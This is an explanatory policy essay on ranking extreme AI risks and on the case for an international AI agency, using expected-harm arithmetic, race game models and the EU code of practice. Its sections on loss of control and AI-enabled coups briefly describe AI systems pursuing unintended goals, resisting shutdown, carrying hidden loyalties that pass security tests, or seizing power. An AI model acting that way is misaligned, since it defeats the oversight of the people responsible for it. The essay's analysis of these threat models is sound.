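# Which extreme AI risks governments should put first, and the case for an international body to manage them

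## The two questions and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to very large disasters, such as an engineered epidemic, the collapse of a country's power grid, or software that nobody can shut down. Governments that take these possibilities seriously must make two decisions: which disasters to guard against first, and whether to create an international agency to deal with them, as states did for nuclear energy and civil aviation. Public debate has often treated these decisions as one since 2023, when a proposal for an AI agency and a public warning about human extinction appeared eight days apart.

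### Extreme, catastrophic and existential risk

A risk is the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide that review of the science. The words "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" describe only severity, so an extreme risk may be likely or very unlikely.

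Extreme risk is the umbrella term for any possible harm from AI on the scale of mass death, national breakdown or worse. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) put the scale at roughly tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. They also included political harms that have no obvious unit of measurement, such as the outbreak of war between states or the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments.

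Each law or study sets its own threshold for catastrophic risk, so a stated chance of "catastrophe" means little unless the reader knows which threshold was used. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about outcomes with more than 1 million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democratic norms. An event that killed 50,000 people would meet Shevlane and colleagues' threshold for extreme risk, but its death toll alone would fall far short of Saeri and colleagues' threshold for catastrophe. The two papers' financial thresholds are close together, and a single severe hurricane can cause 100 billion dollars in damage. Saeri and colleagues concede that the steps on their scale may not match across types of harm, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer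 in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to recover. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one, because humanity could recover.

### Six candidate risks

Six kinds of disaster are the main candidates for priority:

- Biological and chemical weapons: AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, which might let people make a weapon that they could not have made unaided. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers added protections to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out such help to novices.
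- Cyberattack: AI systems can find weaknesses in software and write code that exploits them. In the extreme case an attacker disables power, water, hospitals or payments across a country.
- Loss of control: AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably stop or correct them. This can happen without any malicious user, because training may give a system goals that its developer did not intend.
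- Mass manipulation: Someone uses AI to change the beliefs or behaviour of very many people without their full awareness. The extreme harm would be the breakdown of elections or public order.
- Concentration of power: A few people, companies or states use AI to escape the checks that others hold over them. A ruler who could replace soldiers and officials with obedient software, for instance, would depend much less on their consent.
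- AI in military and nuclear decisions: Commanders come to rely on AI to identify targets, warn of attack or control weapons. A false alarm, or a decision that leaves people no time to think, could then start or widen a war.

The categories overlap. If an AI system broke into hospital computers without being told to, that would be both a cyberattack and a loss of control. Saeri and colleagues had the same problem with their separate categories for people who use AI as a weapon and for dangerous capabilities in the systems themselves. They acknowledged that an AI system that helped make a bioweapon would plausibly belong in both.

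The six also differ in how far a laboratory can study them. Shevlane and colleagues limited their proposals for testing to misuse by people and to systems that pursue the wrong goals. They excluded what they called structural risks, which depend especially on social, political and economic forces, because tests of a model reveal less about those. Much of the danger from concentrated power is structural, so we should expect fewer experiments on it and can infer little from their scarcity about how large the danger is.

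Many serious harms from AI are not on this list. Saeri and colleagues asked about 24 risks in all, including unemployment, inequality and environmental damage. Fraud and discrimination involving AI already hurt people.

### Frontier models, open-weight models and compute

An AI model is a computer program that, in most cases today, has learned its task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Shevlane and colleagues say frontier models should be watched because more capable models create more ways to cause harm and because researchers understand new models less well than old ones. They admit that the boundary is loose, since someone has to choose which tests of capability count and how much weight each one gets.

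A model's parameters, or "weights", are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can monitor customers, refuse requests and withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and nobody can recall it. Publishing the weights in one country in effect makes the model available in every country. Bengio and colleagues add that users can more easily remove an open-weight model's protections and can run it where no one is monitoring, though they also say such models greatly benefit research and people with few resources.

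Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It appeals to regulators because it depends on chips, buildings and electricity, which inspectors can measure, whereas a model's abilities are hard to know before training ends. But a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take only 10^25 in two years, so a rule that applied only above 10^26 would soon miss equally capable models.

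### What it means to prioritise

A government that prioritises a risk devotes more money, staff, legislation and diplomatic effort to it than to other risks. Money might go to vaccine research or to fixing insecure hospital networks. The most important staff are people who can test frontier models, and few governments have many of them. Legislation takes parliamentary time and creates duties that an authority must enforce. Diplomatic effort is limited because ministers can press only a few demands in a negotiation and usually have to concede something in return.

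A risk may need more of one of these resources than the others. Securing vulnerable hospital computers may mainly require money, while preventing a company from releasing an unsafe model may mainly require laws. Declaring every risk a priority does not settle how a government will divide its budget or staff among them.

Standard guidance on risk management also assumes that resources are limited. Saeri and colleagues cite a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which notes that organisations therefore have to triage. They also cite an international standard, ISO 31000, which advises managers to weigh each impact by its likelihood and to put in effort in proportion to the expected harm. However, a disaster that has never happened has no past frequency from which to estimate its likelihood. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma":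 governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed.

### Three existing bodies

Proposals for an AI agency usually borrow from organisations that already exist, and three of them come up most often.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and watches for violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, under a system called nuclear safeguards.

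The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency through which states agree on common standards for international flight. It audits how well each government supervises aviation but leaves that government to supervise airlines.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the Group of Seven (G7) large economies set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its members review one another's controls, and it publishes lists of countries whose controls are weak.

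Ho and colleagues name all three as precedents for a single kind of AI body, which would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. But a body modelled on the IAEA would send international inspectors to the sites where companies build AI, while one modelled on ICAO or FATF would examine governments and leave the companies to national regulators.

### How the two questions became joined in 2023

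The best-known proposal for an agency came from OpenAI, a company that the agency would have regulated. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant future systems far more capable than even an AI that could match people at most intellectual work. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and impose restrictions on deployment and security levels. The three hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this practicable. They suggested that companies first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily and that individual countries then put it into effect.

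OpenAI wanted the authority to focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI should be allowed to say, to individual countries. Developers of models well below the threshold would not need a licence or be audited. OpenAI judged the risks of the systems then on the market to be comparable with those of other internet technologies. Such an authority would have had little to do with the deepfakes and disinformation that worried many officials that year.

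On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists professors from Chinese universities among the supporters and notes that leaders of Meta had not signed.

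The sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* contains no probability or policy and doesn't mention an agency. According to the preamble, the organisation kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks. Nuclear war is there as a measure of how bad the outcome could be, while in OpenAI's earlier post nuclear energy was the model for an institution. A reader can accept the comparison of severity and still doubt that nuclear inspection is a good model for AI, but the two comparisons were published within days of each other, with some of the same names on both.

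António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, addressed both questions on 12 June at a press conference about hate and falsehood online. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, said that the world must take the developers' warnings seriously, but insisted that generative AI must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing. According to TRT World, he then said that he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one because the UN Secretariat had no power to. Lederer (2023), in *UN chief terrified of AI becoming a 'monster' of hate and lies*, described the IAEA as a knowledge-based body with some regulatory powers, which is much milder than the authority in OpenAI's post.

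Five weeks later, Guterres (2023) broadened the idea further. In *Secretary-General Urges Security Council to Ensure Transparency, Accountability, Oversight*, he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body and offered as models the IAEA, ICAO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research but does not carry out inspections. The body would help countries to benefit from AI and reduce its risks, and it would administer whatever monitoring states agreed on. He also told the Security Council that AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already available to the public and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could cross borders with very little trace. Private companies also led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. In under two months, the phrase "an IAEA for AI" had come to mean both an inspectorate for existential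 risk and a general-purpose UN office.

### Why the questions are separate

The priority of a risk depends on how likely and severe it is and on what a government could do about it. The case for an international agency depends on whether one government's efforts fail unless others act too, and on whether the agency could get them to act. Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, agreed that many of the risks are "inherently international in nature" (quoted in *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* notes that international cooperation is complex and costly and that some AI issues do not require it. The paper names four conditions that favour cooperation, none of which measures how many people a disaster would kill: harm crosses borders, companies can move to places with laxer rules, some states lack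 the capacity to regulate, or national rules have to work together.

Concentration of power inside a country shows how the two answers can differ. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted placed the centralisation of power among the five most severe AI risks of the next five years, so a government has reason to rank it high. Suppose the danger is that a head of government will use AI to run the police and the army without the officers who might refuse an unlawful order. A legislature can decide by law who may command such systems and for what purposes. Courts can enforce that law, public auditors can examine what the security services buy, and a competition authority can act against a company that controls too much of the country's compute. A country can take all these steps without another state's consent. An agency whose members are governments is also unlikely to prevent this danger,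 since few governments would let outsiders supervise how they share power at home.

Domestic remedies have limits even in this case. A ruler who is already beyond the courts' control will not restore their power, and no national legislature can stop a foreign state from using AI to dominate its neighbours. But a country whose institutions still work can take most of the measures needed against the domestic danger without waiting for a treaty.

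## How to rank the risks, and which need more than one government

The usual advice is to estimate each possible disaster's expected harm, which is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. To set priorities, a government also has to know whether people could recover from the disaster, how much public action would reduce the risk, and how much others are already doing about it.

### Five criteria

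Probability means the chance of the disaster over a stated period. People often leave out the period, even though a 1% chance per year is about a hundred times as large as a 1% chance per century. Severity is easiest to measure in deaths or money, but neither reflects the harm of losing free elections.

A disaster is irreversible if nobody can later restore what it destroyed. Future generations bear that loss too, so the immediate toll understates the harm. Irreversibility also prevents learning by trial and error. A government that handles an epidemic badly can prepare better for the next one, but nobody would survive extinction to correct the mistake.

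Tractability is the share of a risk that a given sum of money or a given law would remove. A small risk that a government can nearly eliminate may deserve money before a large one that it can barely affect. Neglectedness matters because people usually take the cheapest and most effective measures first, so an extra million dollars tends to achieve more against a danger that few people work on.

### An invented example

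Suppose AI-assisted terrorism creates a 0.5% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 20 million people. The expected toll is 0.5% of 20 million, or 100,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that a complete loss of control over AI would kill all 8 billion people. It would have the same expected toll if its yearly chance were 0.00125%, or one in 80,000 (100,000 ÷ 8 billion).

The ranking depends heavily on the probability that one assumes for extinction:

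| Assumed yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year | Compared with the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | Less than a tenth |
| 0.00125% | 100,000 | Equal |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 8 times |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 80 times |

Raising the estimated chance of extinction from 0.0001% to 0.01% would reverse the order, and there is no record of past extinctions to show which figure is closer. Two risks with the same expected death toll can also differ greatly in how likely they are to happen. Over a century, a 0.5% yearly chance adds up to about a 39% chance of at least one such pandemic, while a 0.00125% yearly chance of extinction adds up to about 0.12%. A government would have a fair chance of using its preparations for the pandemic, but it would probably never learn whether the money it spent preparing for extinction had made any difference.

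The cost of reducing each risk can change the order again. At the 0.01% estimate, extinction's expected death toll is eight times the pandemic's. If a billion dollars a year would cut the pandemic risk by a fifth, it would prevent 20,000 expected deaths a year. If the same billion would cut the extinction risk by only 1%, it would prevent 8,000, so the pandemic programme would come first.

The pandemic would not stay first indefinitely. Suppose the first billion paid for the best measures, so a second billion would remove only a twentieth of the remaining risk. That would prevent 4,000 expected deaths, half as many as a first billion spent on preventing extinction. A sensible government would then fund both programmes and use its ranking to decide where to spend the next billion.

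The example counts only deaths among people now alive. Someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent might judge extinction ten times as bad, and would then treat the two risks as equal if the yearly chance of extinction were 0.000125%. No measurement can settle how much weight those generations deserve. Permanent dictatorship might kill relatively few people, so a count of deaths could greatly understate its harm.

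### Whether the largest disasters must come first

Many people who worry about extinction think its scale alone is enough to rank it first. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, defends a principle that seems to support them: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He illustrates it with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers thought the true rate was nearer one in 100. For AI that could kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

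This sets a low threshold for taking a risk seriously, but it doesn't show which risk should get the most money. If we treat one in 10 million as the yearly chance of extinction, the expected deaths are 800 a year, compared with 100,000 for the pandemic. By Price's standard, a government should not ignore the extinction risk, but if it ranks risks by expected deaths, it could reasonably spend more on the pandemic.

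The principle also faces an objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities of enormous harm must guide decisions, anyone could block any project by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts the objection in general, and relies on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm to screen out fanciful cases. He adds that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny.

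Probability estimates may still lack a sound basis. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, reject attempts to base AI policy on them. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have records of many similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so their figures are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help establish whether it is.

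Price replies that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. NASA's engineers had no large statistical trials of cold seals either, though they did know the part they were worried about. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strong against a policy that depends on one exact probability, but weaker against a policy that remains best across a wide range of them. In the invented example, the first billion spent on the pandemic prevents more expected deaths at any yearly chance of extinction below 0.025%, so officials who disagree a great deal about that chance could still agree to start with the pandemic. That threshold is 20 times the chance at which the two expected tolls are equal.

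### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer measures that help even if their assumptions about AI turn out to be wrong. They centre their strategy on resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They sort the measures into four groups:

- Strengthening society in general, for instance by supporting a free press and fair labour markets.
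- Building the capacity to respond, through research, transparency rules for developers, technical staff in government and international cooperation.
- Preparing specific defences, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers.
- Spreading AI and its oversight widely, through open models, competition and several regulators instead of one.

They argue that the first three groups would help however AI develops. They admit that spreading AI widely might make a superintelligent system harder to control, so their recommendation to do this is cautious, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

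In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. They estimate that publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. If restrictions delay access by only those months, governments should use the time to prepare. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and help hospitals, schools and power companies find flaws in their software. DNA screening would also help stop terrorists who don't use AI.

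It is useful for governments to rank measures as well as risks, since one measure can reduce several risks at once. The argument is most persuasive for biological weapons and cyberattack, because an attacker still needs materials or a vulnerable network after getting help from a model. It is weaker for disasters from which nobody recovers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that secure infrastructure would also hinder a misaligned AI system, and that organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has behaved well in less critical work. The second claim could prove wrong if competition pushed companies or armies to adopt AI before testing it properly.

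Resilience is also harder to achieve than it sounds. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little to build it, because that takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by executive order. A measure can therefore be cheap and technically sound but still score badly on tractability. The policy does appeal to some people who reject its premise. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but allows that the policy conclusions may be correct. Its author reasons that slowing down the defenders is an even worse idea if AI is unusually dangerous.

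### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

Some critics object to prioritizing extreme AI risks at all, saying that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination, fraud and fake pornography. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday for this reason. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the psychological part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

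Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Different groups read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would all read alike. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

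The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, although the second increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely.

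In the second experiment, however, the existential headlines lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment, where ratings rose by an estimated 0.11 points, a change that could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi therefore found no consistent evidence that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms.

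Their experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so they cannot show what happens to budgets. Although a reader can worry about two risks at once, an official who spends a week testing a model for help with bioweapons can't spend the same week examining a welfare algorithm for bias, so work on extreme risks could still crowd out work on other harms. Researchers could check for this by comparing staff, spending and legislation before and after a government took up extreme risks.

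Some researchers also use survey evidence to argue for prioritizing present harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers surveyed in mid-2024 named existential risk as their greatest worry. It concludes that policymakers should concentrate on risks that already concern the public. But asking people for their greatest worry reveals little about their second or third, and a risk that few people put first can still have a high expected harm.

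### Why concentration of power may rank high

Concentration of power ranks low whenever risks are ranked by deaths. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the main argument for taking it more seriously. A coup can fail if enough soldiers and officials refuse to take part, and obedient AI systems would remove that check, even in an established democracy.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. The leader of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that others buy, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a small group could keep to itself the best AI for weapons design, strategy and cyberattack until nobody could resist.

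On the criteria above, the danger stands out for irreversibility, because a ruler who needs no human help has little to fear from a strike or a mutiny. It is also fairly tractable before anyone has the means to carry out such a coup, because a legislature can require audits for hidden loyalties or make the armed forces buy from several suppliers. It also shows some signs of neglect. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 3.9% of researchers named concentrated power as their greatest worry, though that could mean most consider it remote or less pressing.

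An attempted coup could also give misaligned AI an opportunity to seize power for itself. A commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a plotter would have to trust AI systems to help take power and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check.

The argument is weakest on probability, because it assumes AI that can replace most of an army or a civil service, and nobody has a grounded estimate of when such systems will exist or how many leaders would misuse them. Still, the high ranking doesn't depend entirely on that assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to develop like earlier technologies, and they think that if it does, social harms such as concentrated power will matter more than the catastrophic risks. They consider these harms unlikely to be existential but extremely serious. They also warn that defending against superintelligence by central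 control would concentrate power further, so a government that ranks this risk high has to be careful how it tackles the others.

### When one government's action is not enough

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives two reasons why researchers recommend international agreements over domestic rules. Harm from AI crosses borders, and states will probably need one another's help to check compliance because many countries take part in making AI hardware. The hardware supply chain matters once there is an agreement to check, but whether states need one depends on how one country's efforts combine with those of the rest.

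Economists treat protection from a worldwide disaster as a global public good, meaning a benefit that reaches every country whether or not it has paid. Each country is therefore tempted to let others pay. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, explains in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that this problem is harder to solve between countries than within one, because a state can tax its citizens to pay for flood defences but no world government can tax states. An international agreement must therefore be self-enforcing, that is, its members must find it worth keeping.

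Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), distinguishes several kinds of global public good, three of which are especially useful here. A best-shot problem needs only one capable country. Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, gives the example of a missile system that could divert an asteroid. A weakest-link problem needs every country. Eradicating polio is one example, since the virus can spread again from a single place that has not stopped it. A combined-effort problem depends on the total effort of all countries. To limit greenhouse gases, for instance, most large emitters must make cuts, but Monaco's emissions hardly matter.

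The classification below is a judgement, because Barrett was not writing about AI. Most of the risks involve more than one kind of problem, because different measures against the same disaster combine in different ways.

| Risk | Kind of problem | What one state can do | What needs other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Weakest link for access to weapons; best shot for vaccines | Screen DNA orders at home, stockpile medicines | Screening by every supplier, protections on every capable model |
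| Cyberattack | Largely national defence; weakest link where attackers have safe havens | Secure hospitals and power grids | Pursuit of attackers abroad, shared warnings |
| Loss of control | Weakest link; best shot for research | Regulate its own developers, fund research | Limits that every capable developer observes |
| Mass manipulation | Combined effort | Protect its own elections | Fewer campaigns across borders |
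| Concentration of power | Mainly domestic | Divide control of AI by law | Restraint in using AI to dominate other states |
| Military and nuclear decisions | Weakest link among armed states | Keep people in charge of its own weapons | Crisis hotlines, mutual limits |

The case for joint action by governments is strongest for biological weapons and loss of control. If one country found and published a method for controlling advanced AI, every country could use it, but a careless developer anywhere could ignore it. DNA screening has the same weakness, because a terrorist needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders.

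The number of countries that must cooperate changes over time. While only a few can train a frontier model, an agreement among them may be enough. As compute needs fall, more countries will be able to train one, and the release of a dangerous open-weight model would give all the rest access at once. An agreement among a few states could therefore work well at first and later fail, even if every member kept its promises.

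Governments may be able to manage some risks from military AI without much trust in each other. Amir (2026), in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, argues that rivals will not agree to pause AI development because neither could be sure that the other had stopped. He thinks they could still agree to require human approval for any use of lethal force, because an army whose weapons escalate without permission endangers itself first. This may be too optimistic, since human approval takes time and Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told his department that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", according to Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Amir also proposes a direct line for use in crises. This needs two governments but looks easier, because neither gains if the other misreads a false alarm.

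### An illustrative race between two states

Competition can make a shared danger worse even when every government understands it. In a simple model with invented numbers, two states each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to rush. If both are careful, each gains 5. If only one rushes, it gains 10 and the other gets 0. If both rush, neither gets ahead and each gains 5.

Rushing also raises the chance of a disaster that hurts both states. Each state's expected loss is L if one of them rushes and 2L if both do. The table gives A's result first, then B's.

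| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 5, 5 | −L, 10 − L |
| A rushes | 10 − L, −L | 5 − 2L, 5 − 2L |

Suppose L is 2. If B is careful, A gets 8 by rushing and 5 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and −2 by being careful. A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both rush and each gets 1. Each would have got 5 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999) notes that if states play such a game only once, with nobody to enforce a better outcome, the common good is lost.

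Rushing adds 5 to a state's own gain and L to its own expected loss. Each state therefore rushes when L is below 5 and holds back when L is above 5, even without a treaty or a threat. The danger is greatest when L is just below 5. At L = 4, for example, both states still rush, and each ends with −3.

Shared risk assessment matters because each state acts on its own estimate of L. Suppose the true value is 6 but both governments believe it is 2. Both rush, and each ends with −7. If only A knows the true value, A holds back while B rushes. A then gets −6 and B gets 4, though B would have got 5 by being careful too. Evidence that B trusted would have led it to hold back, even with no penalty for rushing. But each government has a motive to exaggerate the danger when talking to its rival, so neither can rely on the other's word. This is an argument for joint tests, or for assessors whom both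 sides accept. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that shared evaluation and incident reporting help only if they cover the actors and activities that create the danger.

Better evidence will not always persuade states to take care. If the true value of L is 2, an accurate assessment will show that rushing is in a state's interest, and it could even encourage a government that had been holding back out of excessive fear. The states then need a way to change the rewards. In this example, a penalty of more than 3 for rushing would make care the better choice whatever the other state did. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, worked in roughly this way. Anomaly recounts that once enough states had signed, its members imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply. He adds that cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals also made agreement easier, an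 advantage that climate negotiators lacked.

Repeated dealings can replace a formal penalty. Suppose both states agree to be careful at L = 2, and each promises to rush forever if the other cheats. A state that cheats gains 3 in the first round and loses 4 in every later round, so it should keep its word unless it cares very little about the future. This works only if the other side detects the cheating, one round of rushing doesn't bring a permanent advantage or an irreversible disaster, and governments keep their predecessors' promises. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that elections often disrupt such commitments, as new leaders put competitiveness ahead of cooperation.

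### Whether there is a race to win

In the model, the state that rushes alone wins a large prize. Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, two American law professors, argue that no such prize exists. Unlike the space race, which ended when somebody reached the Moon, competition over AI has no finish line at which one side keeps the winnings. Knowledge also spreads. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar one four months later. Customers can also switch easily between AI products, so an early leader may not keep them.

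In the model's terms, Arbel and Tokson argue that the gain from rushing is much smaller than 5. If a lone rusher gained 6 instead of 10, and its rival got 4 instead of 0, each state would hold back whenever L was above 1, so the dilemma would disappear at L = 2. Overestimating the prize will therefore lead a government to rush, just as underestimating the danger will. Arbel and Tokson also argue that talk of a race helps to create one, because each country takes the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and responds by investing more.

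Babic and Wong's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026) also rejects the race model, and proposes a stag hunt instead. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Nobody wants to abandon the stag if the others stay, so the hunters need confidence in one another more than they need penalties. Treaty-makers would find confidence easier to arrange than penalties. Barrett's models suggest that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily but coordinate their actions fairly easily, according to Ruhr University Bochum's lecture slides on his work, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021).

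Arbel and Tokson acknowledge cases that do not fit their argument. A few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines for decades, because both depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. An AI system that could improve itself might also turn a short lead into a lasting one, although they expect hardware and electricity to slow it down. They accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but consider it reckless to deploy it before anyone knows how to control it. In the model, the prize and L would then both be very large, and the choice would depend on which one a government believed was larger.

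Leaks make a lead less valuable, but if rivals can copy a powerful system within months, governments and groups that take fewer precautions can eventually copy it too. A country that gave up racing would still depend on everyone who could copy the leader's work to guard against biological weapons and loss of control.

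## What laws and official assessments put on the list

Legislators who write rules for frontier models have to name the disasters they want developers to prevent. Their lists show which dangers a government was willing to put in writing, but not whether those dangers are the most likely or the most severe. A legislature can regulate only what falls within its powers, and it may leave out a serious risk because another authority handles it or because its members cannot agree.

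The European Union and California both list extreme AI risks in their rules for AI companies, and two international groups of scientists have written risk assessments for governments. All four texts cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. None ranks the risks by urgency, although the EU's comes close by separating the risks that companies must always assess from those they need only consider.

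### The EU's four systemic risks

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Companies can meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice. One part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the largest dangers. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. But the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and some estimates suggest there will be hundreds of such models within a few years.

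A company that signs the code agrees to assess four risks in every case:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm: The model makes attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or much more damaging.
- Loss of control: People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: The model enables large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
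- Harmful manipulation: Someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health and fundamental rights. The chapter gives them a long list of examples to draw on, including major accidents, environmental damage, threats to democratic processes and the concentration of power. A company must therefore assess whether its model could help with bioweapons, but it could briefly consider the concentration of power and conclude that its model does not contribute to it.

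The code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. To count as systemic, a risk must come specifically from the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The drafters also listed features that strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, such as harm that is hard to reverse or that a few people could cause. These features resemble two of the criteria for ranking risks, irreversibility and the weakest-link problem, but the drafters did not produce a ranking. The condition about the EU market comes from the Act and probably reflects the EU's legal powers more than the severity of a disaster.

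A risk does not need to be proven to be on the list. Signatories accept the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet assess fully, and agree to consider where AI is heading as well as what it can do now. Each company defines its own tiers of risk and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have already reached. A Commission taskforce has discussed combining these estimates into a forecast for the whole industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A combined forecast would reduce the effect of any one company's quirks, but it would still rely on firms with a commercial interest in what it predicts.

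### California's threshold of 50 people

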